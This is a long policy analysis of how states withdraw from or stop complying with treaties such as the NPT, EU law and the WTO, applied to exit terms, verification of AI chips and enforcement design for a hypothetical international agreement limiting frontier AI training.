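Hungary let fines of €1 million a day accumulate for years, but Orbán's government never gave notice to leave under Article 50 of the EU treaty. About three quarters of Hungary's exports go to other EU members, and most Hungarians want to stay in the Union. Britain left in 2020, but this took three and a half years from the referendum and required new terms for almost all of its trade. Hungary would have lost so much by leaving that the possibility of its exit hardly limited the sanctions the EU could impose. The three Sahel states that left ECOWAS gave up far less, because they kept their currency and, for now, much of their access to ECOWAS markets.

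The NPT gives most members few material benefits that they would miss. Under Article X, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* explains. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A government considering withdrawal must therefore think mainly about what other states would do to it afterwards.

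### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992, more than four years late. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, where it had separated the plutonium. Some of the plutonium from a reactor decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it had declared.

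The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that it suspected held waste from this work. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency of bias. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in noncompliance on 1 April, after the three-month notice period for withdrawal had begun.

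The withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after the United States gave assurances against the use of force at talks in New York, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It remained a party but still did not let inspectors settle the dispute. In May 1994 it began unloading its reactor without setting aside the fuel rods that would have shown how much plutonium it had made.

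In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, an American-led consortium promised two power reactors and, until the first was finished, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to accept full inspections until shortly before the main nuclear components arrived, so questions about its 1992 declaration remained unresolved.

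The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium then stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

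North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Security Council had imposed no penalty for the country's withdrawal from the treaty, but five days after the test it banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. By the end of 2017, after five more tests, the Council had also banned most of North Korea's exports and limited its oil imports, but the country kept its weapons.

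North Korea had little to lose by leaving the treaty in 2003. Oil shipments had stopped, and the promised reactors were years behind schedule. Sanctions came more than three years later, when the country already had a weapon that made attacking it much more dangerous. Threatening sanctions during the notice period might have had more effect, but China opposed them at the time, and one day's notice left no time to negotiate.

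### Is North Korea still a party?

North Korea's claim that it had only one day of notice left to serve depends on whether a state can pause a notice of withdrawal and resume it ten years later. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no provision for pausing one. If the 1993 suspension was really a revocation, North Korea had to give another three months' notice. But if its January 2003 announcement counts as that notice, its withdrawal took effect that April.

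Other objections would keep North Korea in the treaty permanently. In April 1993 Britain, Russia and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether North Korea's reasons for leaving were extraordinary events related to the treaty. But Article X lets the withdrawing state decide this. Some lawyers also argue that a state cannot withdraw to escape the consequences of a breach. Article X contains no such exception, and a state that leaves can still face consequences for earlier breaches.

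The status of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT is less settled than Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which states that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council demanded in 2006 that North Korea retract its announcement, but the treaty gives no body the power to decide who is still a party, and successive NPT conferences have avoided the question. Accepting the withdrawal would confirm that a state can break the treaty and then leave, but rejecting it would mean admitting that a party has tested six nuclear weapons.

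Whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT would make little difference to its obligations, because the UN Security Council ordered it to act as if the treaty and its safeguards agreement still applied. That order binds North Korea as a member of the UN, whose Charter has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty that has no such clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The Council can therefore impose sanctions that continue after a state leaves the NPT, as long as no permanent member vetoes them.

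### Iran's debate about leaving

Iran's parliament began preparing to leave the NPT when UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Its national security committee drafted a bill, but parliament did not schedule a debate, according to Adnkronos' *Iran, Parliament takes first steps for NPT withdrawal* (2025). Members filed more bills after the second round of attacks began in February 2026, bringing the total to at least ten, according to Al-Manar. After the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council, a group of members submitted a bill with the highest level of urgency. The speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, still had to approve it before a debate could start, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*.

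On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, said that examining withdrawal from the nuclear treaty, revising the defence doctrine and building "the necessary deterrence capabilities" had become unavoidable, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that support for leaving had until then come mainly from parliament, and that the Assembly had elected the current leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, in March. But the Assembly asked officials to follow the leader's guidance and did not demand a particular outcome. The leader has the final say over any decision by the national security council, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

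On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had told the ministry of a decision to leave and that Iran remained a party, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. In a statement reported the same day, Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, promised that parliament would pass a law quickly once the state had decided (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Even then, Iran would have to give three months' notice before leaving.

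Parliament is evidently not what keeps Iran in the treaty. During the war of June 2025, 221 of the 223 members present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Parliament then went more than a year without voting on any of the withdrawal bills, which suggests that Iran's leaders would rather threaten to leave than leave. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) quotes analysts who also think the threat may give Iran more leverage than leaving would.

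Iran would also gain less from leaving than it might seem, because it already keeps inspectors out of nearly all its nuclear sites. Withdrawal would mostly make that breach legal. Baghaei said that Iran was fulfilling its obligations, but Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports his qualification that the attacks prevented it from following every procedure as usual. Withdrawal would not end the UN sanctions, and Israel or the United States might treat it as proof that Iran was building a weapon. Some members of parliament have encouraged that view. One said that crowds who used to chant for nuclear energy now chanted for a warhead.

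Russia does not want Iran to leave the NPT, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia has protected Iran in the Security Council and supplies fuel for its Bushehr power station. Iran's safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as Iran is a party to the treaty. Without that agreement, Russia could not lawfully keep supplying the plant unless Iran accepted other safeguards there.

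### Responsibility after leaving

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it but keeps any obligations and liabilities that arose while it was a party, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Iran signed the convention but never ratified it. Lawyers nevertheless generally treat this rule as binding on all states. If Iran left the NPT, it would remain responsible for hiding nuclear material in earlier years. But the IAEA would lose its right to inspect under the safeguards agreement, and therefore the best means of finding out what Iran had hidden. The agency carried out 493 inspections in Iran in the year to June 2025, according to Kommersant.

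A state can remain responsible for what it did under a treaty after leaving it, but this may have little effect. Russia left the Council of Europe in March 2022, and the European Convention on Human Rights stopped applying to it that September. The European Court of Human Rights still rules on what Russia did before the Convention stopped applying, but Russia ignores the judgments.

Several governments and experts have therefore proposed rules on the equipment a state acquired as a member. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had sold if the buyer left its safeguards agreement or the IAEA found the buyer in noncompliance. It also urged them to require that safeguards on the exported items continue after the agreement ended. Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, wanted a binding rule that a state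 withdrawing after a noncompliance finding must surrender the material and equipment it had obtained under safeguards. The IAEA would supervise their removal.

These rules would make it harder for a state to join a treaty, import what membership makes available, and keep it after leaving. They would have had little effect on the two most important cases. North Korea built its plutonium reactor itself, and Iran makes its own centrifuges from designs it bought on the black market. Iran did import the Bushehr plant, but that is not the part of its programme that most worries other governments. Enforcing the rules would also mean recovering equipment from a government that had just refused to let inspectors in.

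### Do strict exit terms discourage joining?

If leaving a treaty is too hard, a government that is unsure how the treaty will work out may stay outside, or join and cheat. Finke makes this point about AI, where a government's view of the risks and benefits could change quickly. Unlike a secret violation, notice of withdrawal at least warns the other members.

Governments often accept longer notice periods than the NPT requires. Using data from Koremenos and Nau's (2010) study of withdrawal clauses in 86 international agreements, Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile. Roughly 24 of the agreements therefore require four months or less, and about 62 require more. The Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice for treaties that allow withdrawal without specifying a period.

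These figures cannot show how much a long notice period discourages governments from joining. A sample of existing agreements leaves out any that failed because the exit terms were too strict, as well as the states that stayed outside for that reason. A year's notice is also a heavier burden in an arms treaty than in a trade agreement, because a rival could use the time to overtake the government giving notice.

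### Two sets of exit terms for an AI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead it. The draft would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. Finke assumes a similar limit on compute, the chips and computing time used for training, in an agreement between China and the members of NATO.

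| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Large chip clusters | Removed from the departing state | No rule on removal |
| After departure | Other members may still take protective action against the state's AI projects | Left open if members dispute the withdrawal |
| Power over other states' AI | Coalition can suppress dangerous projects | Members cannot shut down each other's AI |

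Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a system at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead needs to be free of the limit by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but one company finished a leading AI facility in about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice.

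Under the draft agreement's twelve-month wait for withdrawal, the outsider could finish in month four and train without restriction for eight months before the departing member could legally respond. That member would also have lost its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues would answer that the coalition should stop the outsider, so no member would need to leave. Their terms are reasonable if the coalition can do this, but otherwise a government worried about an outsider has good reason to refuse the terms.

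The draft focuses more on a member that leaves to race ahead. Under Finke's four months' notice, such a member could build data centres during the notice period and start training the day it ended, leaving the others little time to react. Finke recognises a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date, because developers would prepare for the expiry. Removing a departing member's chips would prevent it from racing ahead. But the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and neither could easily make the other hand over its chips. The removal rule is more credible for smaller members, but they would have the least chance of winning a race.

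Finke's method also gives a different answer if the limit on training is lower. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. Reaching the draft's limit would take

10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds on one chip,

or about 29,000 days. A thousand chips would need a month. A government could install a thousand chips in an existing building in much less than four months, so Finke's reasoning would justify even shorter notice under the draft's limit. Finke anticipates this, warning that construction times could fall if the smallest restricted data centre becomes easier to build.

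An agreement could also reduce the need to leave by changing the limit for all members at once. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most of their exit rules apply to a single state that wants to leave. Finke would instead keep the AI limit for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. If that organisation could also raise the limit quickly when an outsider was catching up, members would not have to leave to respond. This would not satisfy a member that wanted to leave because it suspected another of cheating.

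## How members of an AI agreement could stop complying

A government that wanted to escape an AI agreement could stop complying without leaving, as Hungary, Poland and Iran did under other treaties. This section assumes a hypothetical agreement whose members must license any training run above a set amount of compute, declare their large computing sites, admit international inspectors and keep a national regulator. It also assumes that each member passed the necessary laws and set up its regulator in order to join. No agreement of this kind exists, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has similar terms. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

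### Seven forms of relapse

| Form of relapse | Visible sign | Who would probably see it first | Can it be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repealing the licensing law or not enforcing it | A published repeal, or years without a refusal or fine | Local lawyers and journalists, or the regulator's staff | Yes, but only for future training runs |
| Starving or capturing the regulator | Budget cuts, empty posts, a dismissed director | The regulator's staff | Slowly, because experts leave |
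| Widening a military or security exemption | A growing share of compute outside the licensing system | Defence officials and contractors | Easily in law, but the ministry that benefits will resist |
| Delaying or narrowing inspections | Postponed visits, closed rooms | The inspectors | Access can resume, but the gap in the record may remain |
| Running undeclared computing sites | Chips that nobody can account for | Site staff, suppliers or foreign intelligence agencies | The site can close, but its models may survive |
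| Letting national firms work from non-member states | Chips, staff and contracts moving abroad | The firms' employees and chip exporters | Only with the host state's help |
| Keeping an outdated threshold | New models below the limit match older ones above it | Developers and independent testers | Yes, but only for future training runs |

Other members would learn of a repeal within days. Lax enforcement is harder to judge, because a regulator that never refuses a licence may be under political control or may have careful applicants. Staff shortages are also ambiguous, because AI companies pay far more than governments, and a regulator could lose its best engineers even if its government wanted to keep them. As with the underfunded nuclear regulator described earlier, the other members could offer money or experts and see whether the government accepted.

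A postponed inspection can also have an innocent cause, but even a short gap may do lasting damage to the record. Inspectors who return after two months can count the chips again and still not know how they were used in the meantime. The IAEA has a similar problem with Iran's uranium.

An undeclared site is a relapse only if the member declared its sites honestly when it joined. If the member hid the site from the start, it cheated at entry. North Korea did something similar in 1992, when its first declaration to the IAEA did not match the inspectors' samples.

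When a company moves its training to a country outside the agreement, its home government may have broken no rule, but it has still let the company avoid the licensing system that the government set up in order to join. Export controls on AI chips are one way to prevent this, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found such controls in only three.

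A compute threshold can become outdated without any member doing anything. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models trained with a fixed amount of compute more capable over time. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times their proposed limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Sixteen months after that release, a permitted training run at the limit could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1. The threshold would still be in force, but it would no longer prevent the training of models it was meant to stop. No single member would be to blame unless one blocked an update because its own companies benefited from the old threshold, which it could do alone if changes required unanimity.

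### A member that obeys every written rule

Suppose the agreement exempts training "for national defence". When one member joins, its defence ministry uses 5% of the country's large-scale compute. Five years later, the ministry has contracts with all the leading AI companies, and 60% of the country's large-scale compute is exempt. The regulator has enough money, and inspectors find no violations in the remaining 40%.

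The member can argue that the others accepted the wording, that it faces real threats and that only it can judge what its defence requires. These are good arguments against a charge of breaking the text. But backsliding also covers practice, and this member joined by putting its large training runs under licence and now conducts most of them without one. International law requires states to perform treaties in good faith and to read their terms in light of the treaty's purpose, so the other members would also have a legal argument, though it might not succeed.

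A useful test would be how the exempt models are later used. If a company trains a general-purpose model under a defence contract and then sells it to banks and hospitals, defence was at most part of the reason for the exemption. If the model is used only to guide missiles, the exemption is being used as the members agreed, however large it has become. Inspectors would need to know something about the exempt work to apply this test.

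The NPT's standard safeguards agreement deals with a similar difficulty. Paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but the state must tell the IAEA the material's total quantity and composition. An AI agreement could likewise require members to report the total compute under the exemption, but not what the military did with it. The other members would then at least see the share rise from 5% to 60%. Without this figure, they might notice only that the licensed sector had stopped growing.

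### A member whose companies break the rules

Suppose a company trains a model well above the limit in its own data centre and gives the regulator false figures. The government learns of this at the same time as the international inspectors. The company has broken the rules, but it is less clear that the member has.

Under the general law on state responsibility, a government is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed the company or later adopted the conduct as its own. It must still keep its own promises, which here include maintaining a regulator that works. The case therefore depends on what the government did before and after the discovery. A government that funded its regulator, stopped the run and gave inspectors the records has not stopped complying. But a government that had halved its regulator's staff the year before is partly to blame for not knowing about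 the run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using reporting duties to decide who is to blame for a violation. A host government or cloud provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before an international inspector does. Suspicion falls on the company if the government or provider reports the violation, but a government or provider that stays silent may be complicit. This is a sensible starting point, but silence can also result from incompetence, and a government that colluded with a company could still report the violation once discovery seemed likely.

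The IAEA's Board accepted a similar claim of ignorance from South Korea about nuclear experiments, but the experiments had ended and had produced very little material. By contrast, a company's finished model might be the most capable in the world, which would give its home government a strong reason to keep it, even if the government had no part in making it.

### What verification could detect

Two studies examine how well members could check each other's compliance. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for theirs, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. It had not been formally peer reviewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how soon each verification method could be ready. Both studies assume that a well-resourced state is trying to hide a violation, and neither estimates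 the probability of detecting it.

Inspectors could check the location of declared chips almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which governments register their chips, inspectors verify a random sample, and cameras watch for removals. They expected a registry to take less than a year. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously.

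Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The methods that rely on people could start soon, since other treaties and regulators already use them. How well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The paper on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, lists 287 contributors, and the one on Google's Gemini lists 1,254. A secret project might involve far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect that number to fall as AI does more of the research.

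The technical methods could eventually give stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably defeat them until research makes substantial progress. Chips with secure features may come from suppliers that the other side does not trust. External sensors can be added to existing chips, but they infer activity from outside, which leaves a margin of error. Precise measurements might require making and installing millions of devices, one for nearly every AI chip. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Funding for this research was small, with one specialised programme receiving $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

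Using several detection methods together helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had an even chance of exposing a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight. But whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if the project involved only a small, loyal group, so combining them may help less than combining independent methods. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will choose the part of the system where it is least likely to be caught. Excellent monitoring of declared sites therefore adds little if undeclared sites are easy to hide.

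Evidence is weakest for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, and governments could do better. But satellites reliably find only sites with roughly 10,000 or more advanced chips, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of more than 16. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before any other part of verification.

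They also find that if members track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts. This makes accession unusually important, because the other members could demand a full account of a candidate's chips while they can still refuse it. After admitting the candidate, they would mainly have to keep that record complete. A state that had given a full account would find it harder to break the agreement later at an undeclared site, since any chips it moved there would be missing from the recorded total.

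Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites than Baker and colleagues, because inspectors who cannot tell what the chips are doing could, as a last resort, have the power cut. They could do this only with the member's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and political obstacles, but a member that stopped complying would create them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly says that checks on exported chips can detect violations but cannot enforce compliance by themselves. It suggests using export controls to test verification methods before any AI agreement exists.

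Even perfect verification would not address some of the seven forms. For example, inspectors could confirm that every run stayed below an outdated threshold or had a valid exemption. Baker and colleagues say that choosing technical rules that achieve a policy's purpose is a separate, unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart write that tests of AI models are still at an early stage, so members might be unable to verify many of the properties they care about most.

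### Slow procedures and fast technology

Eight years after the Article 7 case against Hungary began, the Council had not voted on whether there was a clear risk of Hungary seriously breaching EU values, and the case remained open even though the government that prompted it had left office. In autumn 2026, Hungarian civil society groups still described the new government's changes as "far from comprehensive", according to HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*.

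AI systems changed much faster over those years. METR, an American organisation that tests them, estimates the longest task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

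These estimates come mostly from software tasks, so they are less informative about other jobs. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by spring 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the trend continued. A model that fails half the time is not dependable, and doubling the length of the tasks it can handle does not necessarily double the danger it poses.

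If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) over t months. Subject to the limits above, the table applies this to three procedures described earlier and includes the slower seven-month rate for comparison.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth at four months per doubling | Growth at seven months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU court's order to suspend Poland's Supreme Court law, from lawsuit to order | 17 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
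| Freezing part of Hungary's EU funds, from the Commission's notice to the Council's decision | Nearly 8 months | About 4 times | About 2 times |
| Iran's second IAEA case, from the finding to the referral | 15 months | About 13 times | About 4 times |

The four-month rate describes only recent progress, so extending the calculation to all eight years would be meaningless. The Article 7 case is also extreme. It was slow mainly because governments avoided a vote, and the order against Poland shows that an international body can act within weeks when one judge has the power to decide.

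Baker and colleagues describe frontier AI development as typically taking several months, so a body that could act in 17 days might stop an unlawful training run before it produced a model. A body that took 15 months would probably be dealing with a finished model, and perhaps its successor.

### Why a trained model may not be recoverable

The EU could release €4.2 billion in frozen funds to Hungary because the money had never left the EU's budget. A closed reactor also stays in place. North Korea later restarted its Yongbyon reactor, but inspectors could monitor it for as long as North Korea let them stay.

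Training produces numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the weights leaves the original unchanged, so a government could delete a prohibited model in front of inspectors and still be unable to prove that no other copy existed. Uranium is easier to account for, because moving some of it to another building leaves less in the first. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips, partly because stored data and algorithms take up so little space.

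Recovery is sometimes possible. If the weights had never left a closely guarded data centre, deleting them might be enough, and Scher and Thiergart suggest this kind of monitoring for the most capable models. Running a hidden copy also requires chips, so members that controlled the large computing sites could limit how widely anyone used it. But Baker and colleagues doubt that a frontier model must run at large scale to be dangerous. If someone publishes the weights, other members can no longer limit who has them. The engineers also keep what they learned, which would make a second attempt easier.

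This changes the earlier arithmetic model, in which a member complied if pS ≥ C. A violator that keeps its model after the sanction has a further gain, G, so the condition becomes

pS ≥ C + G.

With S = 10 and C = 3, a probability p of 0.3 was enough to deter a violation. If the model is worth 5 to the government, p must be at least 0.8. If it is worth 8, no probability is enough, because the government gains 11 (3 + 8) and loses at most 10. The sanction would then have to be much heavier, or come before training finished.

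### Two commitments loosened in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had written the policy itself and changed it openly, so this was not a treaty breach.

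Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It also promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. The argument against the change is that companies are most tempted to neglect safeguards in a close race, and the new condition removes the promise to pause just when it matters most. Both arguments have some force. A binding agreement would weaken Anthropic's argument, because competitors would have to stop too, but a member government could make the same argument whenever a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

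The EU postponed part of its AI Act, its 2024 law regulating AI. Companies were due to meet the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days before that date moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The EU changed its own law through its normal legislative procedure, so the delay was not a treaty breach.

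The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was a fair reason, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. Civil society groups objected that people would go longer without protection and that companies which had prepared on time would gain nothing from having done so. Many member states had also helped create the conditions for the delay by being late to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. In an AI agreement, several members that neglected their regulators could likewise vote to postpone the rules for everyone, and none of them would then be in breach.

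## What enforcement an AI agency would need after entry

The agreement described in the previous section would need an agency to run it, and that agency would need sanctions that still work after a state has joined.

### What the threat of expulsion can deter

In the opening model, membership brought a government 10 a year (B), compliance cost it 3 (C), and it gave next year 0.9 of the weight of this year (d). Its future as a member was therefore worth

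d(B − C) / (1 − d) = 0.9 × 7 / 0.1 = 63.

That model compared complying for ever with violating for ever. An AI violation might happen only once, because a single training run can produce a model that the violator keeps. Let G be everything a government gains from one violation, including the compliance cost it saves that year. Let p be the probability that the other members detect the violation and expel the state. If an undetected violator goes back to complying, expulsion deters the violation only if

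63p ≥ G.

If the gain G is 20, the probability p must be about 0.32. If G is 70, no probability is high enough, because the gain exceeds everything the other members can take away. A government might well value the gain that highly if it expected a model to give it a lasting military lead.

The members can improve these odds by making membership worth more, or by stopping the training run before it produces a model. If they stop every run they detect, a violator that gets caught loses its membership and gains nothing, so a member complies if p ≥ G / (G + 63). For a G of 70, that is about 0.53. The table gives the lowest p that deters a violation.

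| Yearly benefit, B | Value of future membership | G = 20, caught after training | G = 70, caught after training | G = 20, stopped in time | G = 70, stopped in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | Impossible | Impossible | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 63 | 0.32 | Impossible | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 108 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Early detection matters most for governments that get little from membership, since nothing else in the table deters them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take at least 25 years, giving inspectors far more time to find it.

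### Benefits that the other members can stop

A larger B deters violations only if the other members can take the benefit away. The agency should therefore supply something that members need every year, as the EU does with its funds. It could offer chips, access to leading AI models or shared research. A company can cut off access to a model in its own data centre within minutes, but a chip keeps working for years after delivery, and nobody can take back research or model weights that a member has copied. To keep its leverage, the agency should offer access to models without handing over the weights, and license chips for limited periods.

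The leading states, however, supply these things themselves. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China has its own AI companies and chip makers. Both would resemble Germany and the Netherlands, which pay more into the EU than they receive. A country with few chips is easy to sanction but unlikely to train a dangerous model. Yearly benefits would probably have most influence on states in between, such as one that hosts large data centres full of imported chips. Such a state could do serious harm and could not quickly replace its suppliers.

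Cutting off a member would also hurt hospitals and businesses that had no part in the violation. The agency could reduce this harm by leaving existing services running and withholding only new chips and newer models. The penalty would be mild at first and grow as the member fell behind.

### Who establishes the facts

Technical staff should establish whether a breach occurred, and a political body should decide the consequences. If one body does both, it can adjust its assessment to suit the outcome it wants. The European Commission did both when it released money to Hungary in December 2023, which exposed it to suspicion that the release was part of a political trade. The IAEA separates the two tasks better, but its Board has no deadline for acting on a finding. An AI agency's staff should publish a dated finding, and the political body should have to respond by a deadline.

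The separation can never be complete, because whether a military exemption covers a particular training run is partly a political question, and staff depend on governments for evidence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave most intelligence gathering to the members, so some of the evidence against a state would probably come from its main rival. The staff could guard against fabricated evidence by making a finding only after they had inspected the site or the accused state had refused to let them in.

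Governments can also influence the staff through appointments and money. Under the draft, an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China would appoint the head of the technical body, could recall them, and would set and fund the budget. Those two governments would therefore control the people who had to report on them. Giving the head a single long term and fixing the budget several years ahead would better protect the staff.

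### Sanctions that take effect by default

Under most of the procedures described so far, an accused government benefits when nobody acts. An agency can reverse this by letting a sanction take effect unless the members vote to stop it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, has used such a rule since 1995.

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts writes a report for all the members to consider. Under the earlier trade agreement, adopting a report required consensus, so the losing state could block it. Now the members adopt the report unless there is a consensus against it. The winning state would have to join that consensus, so in practice the report always passes. The same rule, called reverse or negative consensus, applies when the loser has not complied and the winner asks permission to retaliate, for example with tariffs.

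The members did not extend the rule to the appointment of appeal judges. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Filling a seat requires ordinary consensus. The United States accuses the body of exceeding its mandate and has refused to agree to new judges, so the body has had too few to hear appeals since December 2019. President Trump's first administration began the blockade and the Biden administration continued it (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*). The United States blocked the appointments for the 100th time on 25 September 2026, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026).

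WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The ruling then "goes into the void", as the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, put it in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In February 2026 the United States, which keeps the Appellate Body empty, appealed to it over a ruling on some US tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

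Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the dispute system has stopped functioning. The Jakarta Post reports that members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026, and that many losing states choose not to appeal. Sixty-one members have also agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, which has resolved two appeals so far, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. But this arrangement works only between states that have already promised to accept the result, and the United States has not joined it.

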